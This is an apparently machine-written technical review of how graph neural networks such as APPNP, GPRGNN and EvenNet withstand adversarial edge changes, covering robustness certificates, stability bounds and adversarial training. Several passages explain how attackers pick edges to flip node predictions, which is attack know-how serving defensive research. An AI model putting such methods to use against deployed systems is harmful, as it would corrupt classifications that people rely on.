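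The most direct evidence that the restart protects APPNP comes from varying the restart probability. Raising it significantly increased the share of robust nodes and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points. Bojchevski and Günnemann recommend setting it as high as accuracy allows. Nodes with many same-class nodes within two steps also had higher worst-case margins, as one would expect if an attacker has to outweigh the influence of those nodes.

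Adding a global budget for removals raised the certified share considerably, especially when the local budgets were large. The local-budget algorithm was also fast, needing a few rounds and a few seconds with 10,000 edges open to change.

They then trained models to have better certificates. A worst-case margin is a sum of logits weighted by PageRank in the worst graph. Its gradient with respect to the logits is therefore those weights, and ordinary training can raise the margin. One training loss replaces the usual margins with worst-case ones. Another adds a penalty whenever a training node's worst-case margin falls below a threshold. Against an attacker who could only remove edges, robust training raised the certified share by up to about 13 percentage points, with the largest gain at the budget used in training. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of predictive quality, rose from 0.70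 to 0.72 with the first loss and 0.73 with the second. The restart was unchanged, so the gains came from better logits alone.

The budgets in these experiments limit the attacker more than they appear to. The attacker could change d − 11 + s links at a node of degree d, or none if that number is negative, where s is the attack strength. It therefore could not change any links at a node with three links until s reached 9. Bojchevski and Günnemann justify the rule by noting that high-degree nodes tend to be more robust, but it also protects the nodes whose predictions are easiest to change. At low strengths, the certificate mostly measures resistance to changes elsewhere in the graph, where the restart should help in theory.

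Tao, Shen and colleagues (2020), however, later found much lower robustness in *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs*. They ran the same certificate with the same restart of 0.15 on the largest connected part of each graph. The attacker could add and remove links at each node, up to the node's degree minus six, with no global limit. The certificate showed that 48% of Citeseer's nodes were robust, 27% of the nodes in a sample of Reddit posts, and only 13% of Cora-ML's. The attacker again could not directly change the links of nodes with six links or fewer, so for most of the nodes that failed, the attacker must have succeeded by rewiring hubs. The bound allows for this because a graph's hubs can together hold a large part of a node's PageRank even if each holds little.

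These percentages measure certified robustness, not accuracy. A node fails the certificate if any one of several worst-case graphs changes its predicted class. When Tao and colleagues used the certificate's perturbations as an ordinary attack on Cora-ML, accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 79.8%.

They also got a different result for robust training, which lowered accuracy on the clean graph in their runs. Depending on the loss, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 71.9% or 73.6% on Citeseer, and from 83.7% to 80.9% or 82.0% on Cora-ML. The share of robust nodes on Cora-ML rose by at most three percentage points. The two teams used different extracts of the data and different attackers, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

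### When the attacker changes the target's own edges

Attackers are most effective when they change t's own links, and there the PageRank bound on distant changes is no tighter than a simpler limit. Since t keeps at least a share α of its weight on itself before and after any attack, its weights can never change by more than 2(1 − α) in total. The PageRank bound improves on this limit only if the altered nodes hold less than α of t's PageRank, and t alone always holds at least α. In the four-node graph with α = 0.1, the PageRank bound allows a change of 8.6 in weights that add up to 1, whereas adding the undirected edge changes them by 0.37.

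Counting how many of t's links change gives a tighter bound. If t has d neighbours and a self-loop, one new link changes its row of P by 2/(d + 2) instead of 2. This helps well-connected nodes, but a single GCN step dilutes a new link in the same way, so the protection does not come from the restart.

Under a direct attack, the restart guarantees that the target node t keeps a weight of α on its own features, or 10% at APPNP's usual setting. In the worst case, the remaining weight goes to the nodes with the most negative margins in the graph. If t's own margin is m and the most negative margin is −h, t is safe against every possible rewiring only if αm exceeds (1 − α)h.

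| Restart α | Factor in the bound, 2(1 − α)/α | Largest h that t withstands under any rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.11 m |
| 0.15 | 11.3 | 0.18 m |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.25 m |
| 0.5 | 2 | m |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 9 m |

APPNP is most accurate when α is between about 0.05 and 0.2, and in that range the guarantee gives almost no protection. For it to suffice, a node's own features would have to favor its class at least four times as strongly as the most misleading node's features favor a wrong one. In practice, t keeps more than α of the weight on itself because of self-loops and walks that return to it, but an attacker can reduce this extra weight. The one-way link in the policy-iteration example cut t's weight on itself from 0.478 to 0.246.

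At α = 1, APPNP becomes a plain neural network, which no edge attack can affect. Some gain in certified share from a larger restart is therefore inevitable, and it means little unless the model still benefits from the graph. The reported accuracy loss of at most 0.5 points suggests that α can be raised from 0.15, but the loss cannot stay that small all the way to α = 1 on graphs whose edges are useful. A fair test would count the nodes that are both robust and correctly classified, then compare that figure with the accuracy of a plain network. Bojchevski and Günnemann counted such nodes on Citeseer, where the figure stayed close to clean accuracy under tight budgets, but their comparisons were with label and feature propagation rather than a plain network.

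The restart limits the damage from distant changes compared with a model that propagates just as far but has no restart. But a two-layer GCN's prediction for t does not change at all if both ends of an altered edge are more than two steps from t. The restart thus reduces a risk that APPNP's longer reach created, and the bound gives no reason to expect APPNP to withstand changes to the graph better than GCN.

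### How far the guarantee carries over to APPNP

APPNP's symmetric normalisation, which *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) attributes to the wish to match GCN, affects how the model responds to attack. If APPNP and π-PPNP both have self-loops and run to convergence, the weight that a target t gives a node v in APPNP is its random-walk weight in π-PPNP times √((d_t + 1)/(d_v + 1)). A target of degree 15 therefore gives a node of degree 3 twice the weight it would have in π-PPNP. Changing an edge can also change the degrees in this ratio, so a certificate that one model is robust does not prove that the other is.

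The certificate also treats links as one-way. The attacker can make t aggregate from x without making x aggregate from t, which is a realistic threat on the web but not in an undirected citation graph. In the four-node graph, an undirected edge left t with a margin of 0.265, because x also gained a link back to t. The one-way link turns x into a dead end, where the walker stays until the next restart, and t's margin drops to −1.21. With the same one-way link, the margin is only down to 0 after one step of S and −0.25 after two, so here APPNP's long reach harms t more than its restart protects it.

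Every undirected attack is also a permitted one-way attack if the local budgets at both ends of each changed edge allow it. A node that passes the certificate is therefore also safe from these undirected attacks, provided they leave the spanning tree alone. A node that fails may be vulnerable only to one-way changes that no undirected attacker could make, so the 13% figure for Cora-ML probably understates the robustness of π-PPNP in the usual undirected setting.

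### Certificates since 2019

Later work has extended the π-PPNP certificate more than it has tested the restart. Tao, Shen and colleagues asked which node pairs a defender should protect from change. Protecting 1% of all pairs doubled the share of robust nodes in Cora-ML to 26%, though that is about ten times as many pairs as the graph has edges. *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) protected whole nodes instead. Fixing the connections of 5% of the nodes raised the number of robust nodes by 79%, 294% and 100% on three graphs. These large gains from few nodes are consistent with the PageRank identity, in which all damage to t passes through altered nodes in proportion to the PageRank that t gives them.

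*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) generalises existing graph certificates, including policy iteration for π-PPNP, so that they can weight edge additions and deletions differently when measuring the size of an attack. This could be used to model a network where fake links are easy to add but genuine ones are hard to remove.

The evidence on α itself concerns changes to node features rather than edges. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) certifies models against feature changes in the training data, in the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, where the attacker controlled a tenth of the unlabelled nodes, a larger restart raised APPNP's certified accuracy when the feature changes were large and lowered it when they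 were small. A plausible reason is that averaging over many neighbours smooths out minor corruption but also lets in major corruption. The pattern appeared only when the attacker poisoned unlabelled nodes, and it does not carry over directly to changes in edges.

Recent certificates against poisoned edges rely on voting. The defender splits the edges into groups, trains a separate model on each group, and takes a majority vote. One added or deleted edge affects only one group, so a class with a wide lead is guaranteed to win even after several changes. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports tolerating up to 25 altered edges in node classification, and *AGNNCert* (2025), a related method that also divides the graph, reports up to 200.

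Counts like these, like the effect of a larger restart, need to be compared with a plain network. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, point out that edge changes cannot affect a plain network, so certified accuracy below the plain network's is trivial. By this standard, they found the 25-edge method's edge guarantees vacuous. The main difficulty is that the groups contain too few edges. On Cora-ML, using more than 50 groups leaves almost no edges in each. They addressed this with a form of self-training in which each model predicts classes, then adds artificial edges between nodes it confidently places in the same class. This brought accuracy without an attack back to about 76% and raised certified accuracy above the plain network's.

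The method gave similar guarantees for GCN, APPNP and a third model, GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. This is the newest certificate that includes APPNP itself. It shows no special benefit from the restart, but it could hardly have shown one, because the method counts only how many models agree and assumes that one altered edge can completely change the model trained on it, whatever its propagation rule.

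## The view that the shape of the filter decides

The restart is only one way to set the coefficients of a propagation rule. Another explanation of vulnerability is based on the graph filter g(λ), which all the coefficients together define. Two versions of this explanation lead to different recommendations. Stability theory, which grew out of signal processing, favours filters whose output changes slowly with λ. EvenNet, a model from 2022, keeps only the coefficients of even steps, on the grounds that a neighbour's neighbour is a more reliable guide to a node's class than a neighbour.

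### A bound on how much the output can change

Let S′ be the propagation matrix after an attack, and let E = S′ − S. For two steps of propagation,

S′² − S² = S′E + ES,

as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a signal, where a signal's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. S and S′ both have norm 1, so neither term on the right can have a larger norm than E, and S² changes by at most twice the norm of E. The same expansion of S^k has k terms with one E in each, so S^k changes by at most k times the norm of E. Adding up the powers with their coefficients gives, for a signal of length 1,

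change in the output ≤ (|γ_1| + 2|γ_2| + … + K|γ_K|) × norm of E.

*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) proved this bound for every polynomial filter. The bound applies to evasion because it assumes the coefficients and the signal stay fixed. γ_0 does not appear in it because changing edges cannot affect a node's own logits.

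When the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1, the sum in brackets is the average number of steps that information travels. It is 1 for a single GCN step and 2 for S². For APPNP it equals (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^K, which is 5.86 at α = 0.1 and K = 10, and just under 1 at α = 0.5 with the same K. With infinitely many steps it would be (1 − α)/α, or 9 at α = 0.1. That is half the factor of 18 in the PageRank bound, which also grows with the length of the walk.

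By this measure, ordinary APPNP is almost three times less stable than two GCN steps. But in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) found that APPNP withstood attacks much better than GCN, although they probably used a larger restart than usual. The four-node graph shows where the bound goes wrong. With symmetric S, adding the edge between the target t and the hostile node x produces an E with norm 0.704. The table compares the bound with the largest change this edge can cause in any signal of length 1, and with t's remaining margin.

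| Rule | Sum of k times the size of γ_k | Bound on the change | Actual largest change | New margin of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of S | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.104 |
| S² | 2 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.172 |
| APPNP, α = 0.1 | 5.86 | 4.13 | 0.83 | 0.189 |
| APPNP, α = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.510 |
| GPRGNN, γ = (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.586 |

For ordinary APPNP, the bound of 4.13 is useless. Neither the old filter nor the new one can lengthen a signal, so the change can never exceed 2. The bound is so high because it adds a separate worst case for each power Sᵏ, and these worst cases grow with k although the real change soon levels off. The actual largest changes for APPNP and S² are nearly equal.

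Even the exact largest change does not reliably predict whether t is still classified correctly. It is smaller for one step of S than for S², yet t is misclassified only under one step. The signal that changes most in this graph has most of its weight on x, because x goes from averaging only itself to sharing half its weight with t. The bound covers this worst signal over the whole graph. The attacker cannot choose the signal, which consists of the trained logits, and only has to push t's margin below zero.

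### Which edge changes are harmless

The norm of E depends on which edges the attacker changes and not on the coefficients, so bounding it can identify edge changes that are safe under every rule. Kenlay and colleagues first did this for rewiring that leaves every degree as it was. Take two edges, u–v and u′–v′, delete both, and add u–u′ and v–v′. Let R_u be the number of such operations that involve node u, d_u its degree, and δ_u the smallest degree among the nodes it gains or loses as neighbours. The norm of E is then at most the largest value, over all nodes u, of

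2R_u / √((d_u + 1)(δ_u + 1)).

One rewiring among nodes of degree 3 gives 0.5, compared with 0.02 among nodes of degree 99. Changes therefore do little harm if they involve well-connected nodes and are not concentrated around any one of them. Giving self-loops more weight can also reduce the effect.

Real attacks mostly add edges, which changes degrees. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, extended the analysis to any mix of additions and deletions, using a propagation matrix without self-loops. For each node, they add up the weights of the deleted edges, the weights of the new edges, and the changes in the remaining edges' weights as degrees change. All three are small if degrees are high and no node near the change gains or loses a large fraction of its edges.

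Their bound applies only if no node in the neighbourhood doubles its degree, so it does not cover adding an edge to a node that has only one. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three. A better proof could not make such changes safe in this sense, because the norm of E is always at least as large as the biggest change in any single entry. With self-loops, joining two nodes that had one edge each creates a new entry of 1/3. This agrees with the experiments by Hussain and colleagues, in which edges between low-degree nodes did the most harm. But E is the same for GCN, APPNP and GPRGNN, so these results help to tell dangerous edges from harmless ones but do not show which model withstands them best.

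### The integral Lipschitz condition

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, looked at the slope of the filter instead of the size of its coefficients. Changing a graph moves its eigenvalues, and where g is steep, even a small move changes the output a lot. Suppose that every edge weight grows by a small fraction ε. Each eigenvalue λ then moves by ελ, so the largest eigenvalues move furthest. This motivates the requirement that

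|λ g′(λ)| ≤ C for every λ,

where g′ is the slope of the filter and C is a constant. Gama and colleagues call a filter that satisfies it integral Lipschitz. Such a filter may be very steep near λ = 0 but has to flatten out at large eigenvalues. They proved that its output changes by at most about 2C(1 + δ√N)ε, where ε measures the perturbation relative to the existing weights, N is the number of nodes, and δ measures how far the eigenvectors of the perturbation differ from those of the graph.

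The filters this condition favours depend on the matrix used. Signal processing often uses the Laplacian, here I − S, whose eigenvalues are 1 − λ. Smooth patterns then have eigenvalues near zero and sharp patterns have large ones, so the condition favours filters that separate smooth patterns finely and treat all sharp patterns much alike. APPNP fits this description well. On Cora, where self-loops keep the eigenvalues of S above about −0.5, APPNP with α = 0.1 and K = 10 satisfies the condition with C of about 0.30, while S² needs 1.5. If the condition is applied to S itself, the smoothest pattern has the largest eigenvalue, and the constants are 5.86 for APPNP and 2 for S², which reverses their stability ranking.

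The ranking that favours APPNP gives no guarantee against an added edge. In a connected graph, I − S has eigenvalue zero for only one pattern, in which each node's value is proportional to √(degree + 1). The relative perturbations in the theorem preserve this pattern, but adding an edge changes it by raising the degrees of two nodes. Gama and colleagues did not intend the theorem for crafted attacks, which they excluded from their study of errors in estimating a graph and changes over time.

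They also describe their bounds as loose. Since δ can be as high as 8, the factor 1 + δ√N can reach about 417 on a graph the size of Cora. In their experiment, a network predicted users' ratings of *Star Wars* from a graph of 1,582 films, with edges between films that received similar ratings. A training penalty on steep filters made the output steadier when the graph changed, without reducing accuracy (the prediction error was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.84 without it). The experiment did not test changes chosen to do harm.

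This advice is harder to apply to heterophilic graphs, because a filter that is flat at high frequencies cannot separate one sharp pattern from another. Gama and colleagues argue that neural networks avoid this problem through their non-linearities, which spread information from high frequencies to lower ones, where a stable filter in the next layer can detect it. GCN's ReLU can do this between layers, but APPNP and GPRGNN have no non-linearity during propagation, so they have no later filter to recover what a flat one loses. GPRGNN's filters don't have to be flat, however, and under adversarial training it learns filters that contradict the advice.

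In 2026, *Convex--Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* used the slope |g′(λ)| as a measure of sensitivity. For APPNP at its usual settings, the slope is 5.86 at the smoothest pattern and 0.09 at λ = 0; for S², it is 2 and 0. The slope at the smoothest pattern matters less than it may appear, because the largest eigenvalue of S is always 1 and an attacker can move only the eigenvalues below it. The paper also proves a stability bound for quadratic filters. Applied to S², it gives a constant of 6 for small perturbations, three times the constant from Kenlay and colleagues. Both constants are for the same filter, so differences of this size come from the method of proof, not the model.

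The same paper argues that a quadratic filter can cancel an attack, and gives the example I − S², where S has no self-loops. This filter subtracts from each node the signal that arrives in two steps. If the attacker links the target to a node whose neighbours have similar features, the two-step signal through the new edge is about as large as the one-step signal that a GCN would receive. The paper concludes that the two signals cancel, but this filter has no one-step term, so the new edge still shifts the target about as much as it would in a GCN, in the opposite direction.

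The paper's experiments used DICE, an attack that uses the true labels, but no model, to delete edges within classes and add edges between them. When DICE changed 10% of the edges in WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science, GCN fell from 82.0% to 60.6%. BernNet and JacobiConv, which learn high-order polynomial filters, fell only from 83.8% to 71.9% and from 83.1% to 69.7%. One would expect the opposite from the polynomial bound, since it penalises high powers. The paper's own model did best, falling from 85.5% to 77.6%, but it also adjusts how much each node relies on an unfiltered copy of the features, so the result cannot be attributed to the shape of its filters. The experiments did not include APPNP or GPRGNN.

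### How attacks change homophily

The case for EvenNet starts from attackers' tendency to link nodes of different classes, which lowers the graph's homophily. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in a simplified homophilic graph, a single change increases the attacker's objective only if it adds a link between nodes of different classes or removes one between nodes of the same class. Their proof assumes that features reveal the class apart from some uniform noise, that every node has the same share of same-class neighbours, and that the model is S² with row-normalised weights. Even in this setting, many changes that lower homophily do no damage.

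In heterophilic graphs, two steps of propagation bring the target the features of both the attached node and its neighbours, which mostly belong to other classes. If the attached node has enough neighbours, they can outweigh it, and linking the target to a node of its own class becomes the harmful move. This requires both nodes to have many edges. With five classes and a target of degree 10, the attached node needs at least seven edges, and the graph must be strongly heterophilic.

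Zhu and colleagues tested the theory by letting Nettack change one edge per target. On three citation graphs, all 424 successful attacks lowered homophily, and all but one of them added an edge. On two less homophilic graphs, a Facebook network and a patent network, only 50% and 65% of the successful attacks linked nodes with different true classes, but all of the successful attacks linked nodes that GCN had *predicted* to be in different classes. The attached nodes almost always had one or two edges and never more than five, so the case in which same-class links are harmful never arose.

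Zhu and colleagues concluded from this that a model should handle a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. In the simplified setting, putting more weight on the node itself than GCN does reduces the damage from a harmful change. They count both APPNP and GPRGNN as having this design, since each has a separate term for H. They tested both models against poisoning by Nettack, with as many changes as the target has edges, and by Metattack, with changes to 20% of all edges. Both attacks used GCN as the stand-in model, so for APPNP and GPRGNN they were transfer attacks.

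| Accuracy, % | Cora targets, clean | Cora targets, Nettack | Citeseer targets, Nettack | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 32.0 | 49.4 |
| GPRGNN | 82.2 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 48.3 | 35.3 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 |
| Plain network | 64.4 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 64.6 | 67.7 |

The separate term clearly isn't enough, because GPRGNN has one and was barely better than GCN under Nettack and much worse under Metattack on Citeseer. GPRGNN learns its coefficients on a graph where neighbours are useful, so nothing makes it put much weight on γ_0. APPNP held up far better, but its accuracy on the clean Cora targets was about ten points below GCN's. APPNP normally matches or beats GCN, so a gap this large suggests a restart probability well above 0.1. In that case the polynomial bound would also predict that APPNP is stable. The plain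 network did better than APPNP in every attacked column.

Certificates showed the same order more clearly. Zhu and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes the majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a few further changes are guaranteed not to overturn it. On Cora, correctly classified nodes could withstand an average of 1.86 added edges under APPNP, 0.63 under GPRGNN and 0.06 under GCN. For deleted edges, the averages were 8.5, 4.4 and 1.8. As with the share of robust nodes under π-PPNP, any model can score higher on this measure by relying less on the graph.

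### Why EvenNet leaves out the odd steps

*EvenNet* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different response to falling homophily. Its model has the same form as GPRGNN, with learned coefficients, but keeps only the terms for even numbers of steps, including zero. It leaves out self-loops, which would let information from direct neighbours back in through S².

The spatial argument borrows a saying from the theory of social networks: the enemy of my enemy is my friend, and so is the friend of my friend. Suppose there are two classes and a share h of edges joins nodes of the same class. A neighbour then shares a node's class with probability h. A neighbour's neighbour does so if both edges stay within a class or both cross between classes, which has probability

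h² + (1 − h)² = 1/2 + 2(h − 1/2)².

The probability that a neighbour's neighbour shares a node's class is never below one half. If h falls from 0.8 to 0.2, most neighbours no longer share the node's class, but a neighbour's neighbour still does with probability 0.68. Lei and colleagues generalise this by treating h as equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, odd steps carry no information on average, and dropping them makes the filter's usefulness vary less.

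However, an attacker with a small budget doesn't draw h at random and usually cannot push it far enough for the symmetry to help. If h falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the probability that a neighbour shares a node's class drops from 0.3 above one half to 0.1 above. For a neighbour's neighbour, the margin drops from 0.18 to 0.02, a much larger proportional loss. The saying also fails with many classes, because two nodes that both differ from a third can easily differ from each other. With Cora's seven classes, if they were equally likely and no edges joined nodes of the same class, a neighbour's neighbour would share a node's class with probability 1/6, barely above the 1/7 expected by chance.

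Measurements on real graphs favor EvenNet more than this formula does. After Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, Lei and colleagues measured one-step homophily of 0.42 in the training graph and 0.70 in the test graph, a gap of 0.28. Two-step homophily was 0.52 and 0.65, a gap of 0.13. After MinMax, another poisoning attack, the two-step gap was only slightly smaller than the one-step gap, at 0.32 compared with 0.38.

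The effect on a single node depends on which node the attacker connects to it. The earlier example of t and its two friendly neighbours shows this if we remove self-loops and row-normalise the weights. After the attacker adds an edge from t to x, which has no other edges, one step gives t a margin of (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3. Two steps give it a margin of 1, because every two-step walk from t returns to t, so x's features never reach it. If x has one other, equally hostile neighbour, t's margin after two steps is 1/3; with three such neighbours it is 0, and with more it is negative. An attacker who knew that the model used only even steps would therefore look for a well-connected node deep inside a hostile class, which an attacker who computes the attack on GCN has no reason to do.

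In spectral terms, a filter with only even powers is symmetric, with g(λ) = g(−λ), so it treats the smoothest and sharpest patterns alike and suppresses those in between. The differences between classes lie mostly in smooth patterns on a homophilic graph and in sharp ones on a heterophilic graph. Lei and colleagues define a loss that compares the filtered features with the true labels at each frequency, and prove that the gap in this loss between a homophilic and a heterophilic graph is smaller for an even filter than for a filter with all powers.

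The proof assumes that the eigenvalues reach −1, which without self-loops requires a connected component whose nodes split into two groups with edges only between them. A small gap also doesn't mean a small loss. A plain network's filter, g(λ) = 1, is symmetric too, and passes the same test without using the graph.

### EvenNet against GCN and GPRGNN

The most striking results come from artificial graphs with 3,000 nodes, two classes and an average degree of 5. Lei and colleagues trained each model on one graph and tested it on another with either the same or the opposite homophily. When both graphs had homophily of 0.92, GPRGNN scored 95.9%, EvenNet 95.3% and GCN 75.2%. When homophily was 0.92 in training and 0.08 in testing, GPRGNN fell to 53.5% and GCN to 60.3%, while EvenNet still scored 94.6%. A version of GPRGNN with a training penalty on the odd coefficients scored 93.9%, which supports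 the claim that the odd steps caused the failure. But no realistic attacker could replace nearly every edge within a class with an edge between classes, and two classes of equal size are the ideal case for the argument.

In an evasion test, DICE made changes to the test graph equal to between 40% and 160% of its number of edges. On ACM, a network of 3,025 nodes in three classes, EvenNet's accuracy stayed at 88% to 89% as the changes rose to 120%, while GPRGNN's fell from 79.3% to 63.4%. BernNet and pGNN, two other models with learned or adaptive filters, kept the odd steps and still stayed above 81%. The odd steps alone therefore cannot explain GPRGNN's drop.

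For poisoning, Lei and colleagues changed 20% of the edges with Metattack and MinMax, again computing the attacks on GCN. They averaged the results over five splits of the nodes into training and test sets.

| Accuracy after poisoning, % | GCN | GPRGNN | EvenNet | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Metattack | 63.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 58.6 |
| Citeseer, Metattack | 62.0 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 62.9 |
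| ACM, Metattack | 68.3 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 85.7 |
| Cora, MinMax | 69.2 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 59.8 |
| Citeseer, MinMax | 68.0 | 72.8 | 73.5 | 63.7 |
| ACM, MinMax | 69.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 85.7 |

EvenNet came first every time, but it beat GPRGNN by only 0.7 to 1.6 points, and GPRGNN's results typically varied by one or two points between divisions. GPRGNN, which keeps all its odd steps, beat GCN by 5 to 20 points, so it already had most of EvenNet's advantage over GCN. Unlike in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, both models also beat the plain network throughout, so they were still getting useful information from the poisoned edges.

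EvenNet's advantage over GPRGNN disappears when changes are random and homophily differs little between the training and test graphs. With random changes amounting to 60% of Cora's edges, GPRGNN scored 76.7% and EvenNet 76.0%. Under the MinMax attack, EvenNet scored 2.5 points higher than GPRGNN on Chameleon and 0.7 points higher on Squirrel, both heterophilic graphs, but all the models on Squirrel scored close to the plain network. Without an attack, dropping the odd steps lowered the score by 1.1 points on Cora, 1.5 on Citeseer and 2.1 on Squirrel.

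These margins look small compared with the differences between the two papers. Both Zhu and colleagues and Lei and colleagues ran the same variant of Metattack on Cora with a 20% budget, computed it on GCN, and trained on 10% of the nodes. GPRGNN scored 48.3% in one paper and 76.3% in the other, and GCN scored 32.0% and 63.8%. Lei and colleagues tried several starting values for GPRGNN's coefficients, which may explain part of the difference in GPRGNN's scores, but not the difference in GCN's.

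## The view that a trainable filter must learn robustness under attack

A designer chooses a restart, a flat filter or a filter of even powers before training. Gosch and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model should instead learn its filter while under attack. In their method, adversarial training, an attack algorithm changes the training graph at every training step to hurt the current model, which then trains on the changed graph. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have lasted for image classifiers, but it had achieved little on graphs. Gosch and colleagues attributed this partly to the models used. GCN and APPNP cannot change how they propagate, so adversarial training can only adjust their logits. GPRGNN and ChebNetII, another model with a trainable filter, can also move weight away from the propagation steps that an attacker exploits.

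On this view, GPRGNN can gain more robustness from adversarial training than APPNP can, though its design alone does not make it much safer. Gosch and colleagues compared the two using the same small neural network, the same propagation matrix and ten propagation steps. They fixed APPNP's restart probability at 0.1 and let GPRGNN learn its eleven coefficients from random starting values. After adversarial training, GPRGNN withstood attacks on the citation graphs Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed much better than APPNP did.

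### The objective and the training loop

Adversarial training looks for the model that does best on the worst permitted graph:

min over θ, max over G̃ in B(G), of the sum over labelled nodes i of ℓ(f_θ(G̃)_i, y_i).

Here θ contains all the model's learnable parameters, including the γ_k in GPRGNN. B(G) is the set of graphs that an attacker can make from the clean graph G within the budget, f_θ(G̃)_i is the model's output for node i on the changed graph, and y_i is the node's true class. The loss ℓ is based on the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which flattens out far from zero, so nodes that are already clearly right or clearly wrong have little effect on the attack or the training.

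Gosch and colleagues combined this with self-training. They first trained an ordinary model on the clean graph, used it to predict classes for the unlabelled nodes, and added those nodes to the sum with the predicted classes as labels.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly at this size, so the training loop alternates between attacker and model:

1. Train for ten warm-up epochs on the clean graph.
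2. Run 20 steps of a gradient-based attack on the current model, starting again from the clean graph.
3. Update the model's weights once on the resulting graph.
4. Attack the validation nodes under the updated model, and save the weights if the validation loss is the lowest so far.
5. Return to step 2. Stop after 200 epochs without improvement, or after 3,000 in all.

The loop also attacks the validation nodes, so it keeps the model that performs best under attack rather than on clean data. In the main experiments, the attacker could change 20% of the edges during training. Gosch and colleagues used two attacks: PR-BCD, which is limited only by a global budget, and LR-BCD, which is also limited by a local one. They tested the finished models with at least 400 steps of each attack, a more thorough search than the one used in training.

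### Which coefficients an attack rewards

The four-node example shows how attacks can reshape a filter. The margin of the target t is a weighted sum in which γ_k multiplies the margin t would have if only step k counted. A training update that raises t's margin therefore changes each γ_k in proportion to the margin it multiplies. The table gives these margins, computed with row-normalised S. In the last row, the attacker links t to three separate nodes like x, each with a margin of −3.

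| Margin of t from step k alone | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One hostile edge | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Three hostile edges | 1 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.56 | −0.48 |

On the clean graph, nothing in training favors one propagation step over another. With one adversarial edge, the update raises γ_0 the most, leaves γ_1 unchanged and raises the later coefficients slightly. With three, it raises γ_0 and lowers all the others. Since t started with two edges, a local budget of half its degree would allow one new edge but not three.

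Making γ_1 negative would not solve the problem, because at the next epoch the attacker would link t to nodes that strongly favour the correct class. Three such nodes with margins of +3 would give a one-step value of 2, and a negative γ_1 would then lower t's margin. Against three well-chosen edges, the best γ_1 for t is zero. The best γ_2 is also zero, but a small positive γ_2 lowers t's margin by only a third as much as an equal γ_1.

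When APPNP is trained against the same attacks, its coefficients stay fixed, which limits what adversarial training can do. Training can still improve the logits, for example by making t's own margin larger or the hostile margins less extreme. Robust training of π-PPNP had already worked this way, with the restart probability unchanged.

### ChebNetII's version of a trainable filter

He, Wei and Wen (2022), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Chebyshev Approximation, Revisited*, introduced ChebNetII as a better way to learn a polynomial filter. GPRGNN builds its filter from the powers 1, λ, λ², λ³ and so on. ChebNetII uses Chebyshev polynomials, which follow the rule

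T_0(x) = 1, T_1(x) = x, T_k(x) = 2x T_{k−1}(x) − T_{k−2}(x),

so that T_2 = 2x² − 1 and T_3 = 4x³ − 3x. High powers such as x⁸ and x¹⁰ are nearly the same curve between −1 and 1, whereas T_8 and T_10 oscillate at clearly different rates.

He et al. measured 79.3% accuracy on Cora for a model that learns one unconstrained coefficient for each Chebyshev polynomial, below GCN's 81.3%. They attribute this to overfitting. The Chebyshev coefficients of a smooth function have to shrink as the degree k grows, but unconstrained training can give large coefficients to the polynomials that oscillate fastest. Dividing each coefficient by k alone raised accuracy to 82.7%.

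ChebNetII avoids the problem by learning the height of the filter at K + 1 fixed points, x_j = cos((j + ½)π/(K + 1)), and drawing the polynomial through them:

g(x) = c_0/2 + c_1 T_1(x) + … + c_K T_K(x), where c_k = 2/(K + 1) × the sum over j of γ_j T_k(x_j).

With K = 2, the points are 0.87, 0 and −0.87. If the model learns heights of 0, 0.5 and 1 there, the formula gives the straight line 0.5 − 0.58x. This is a low-pass filter, because ChebNetII uses the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops and with its sign reversed, which places the smoothest pattern at x = −1. A γ in GPRGNN is thus the weight of a distance in the graph, while a γ in ChebNetII is the strength with which a certain frequency passes. (The version of the formula in the paper by Gosch and colleagues leaves γ out of the inner sum. Taken literally, it would cancel every term after the first, so it is probably a misprint.)

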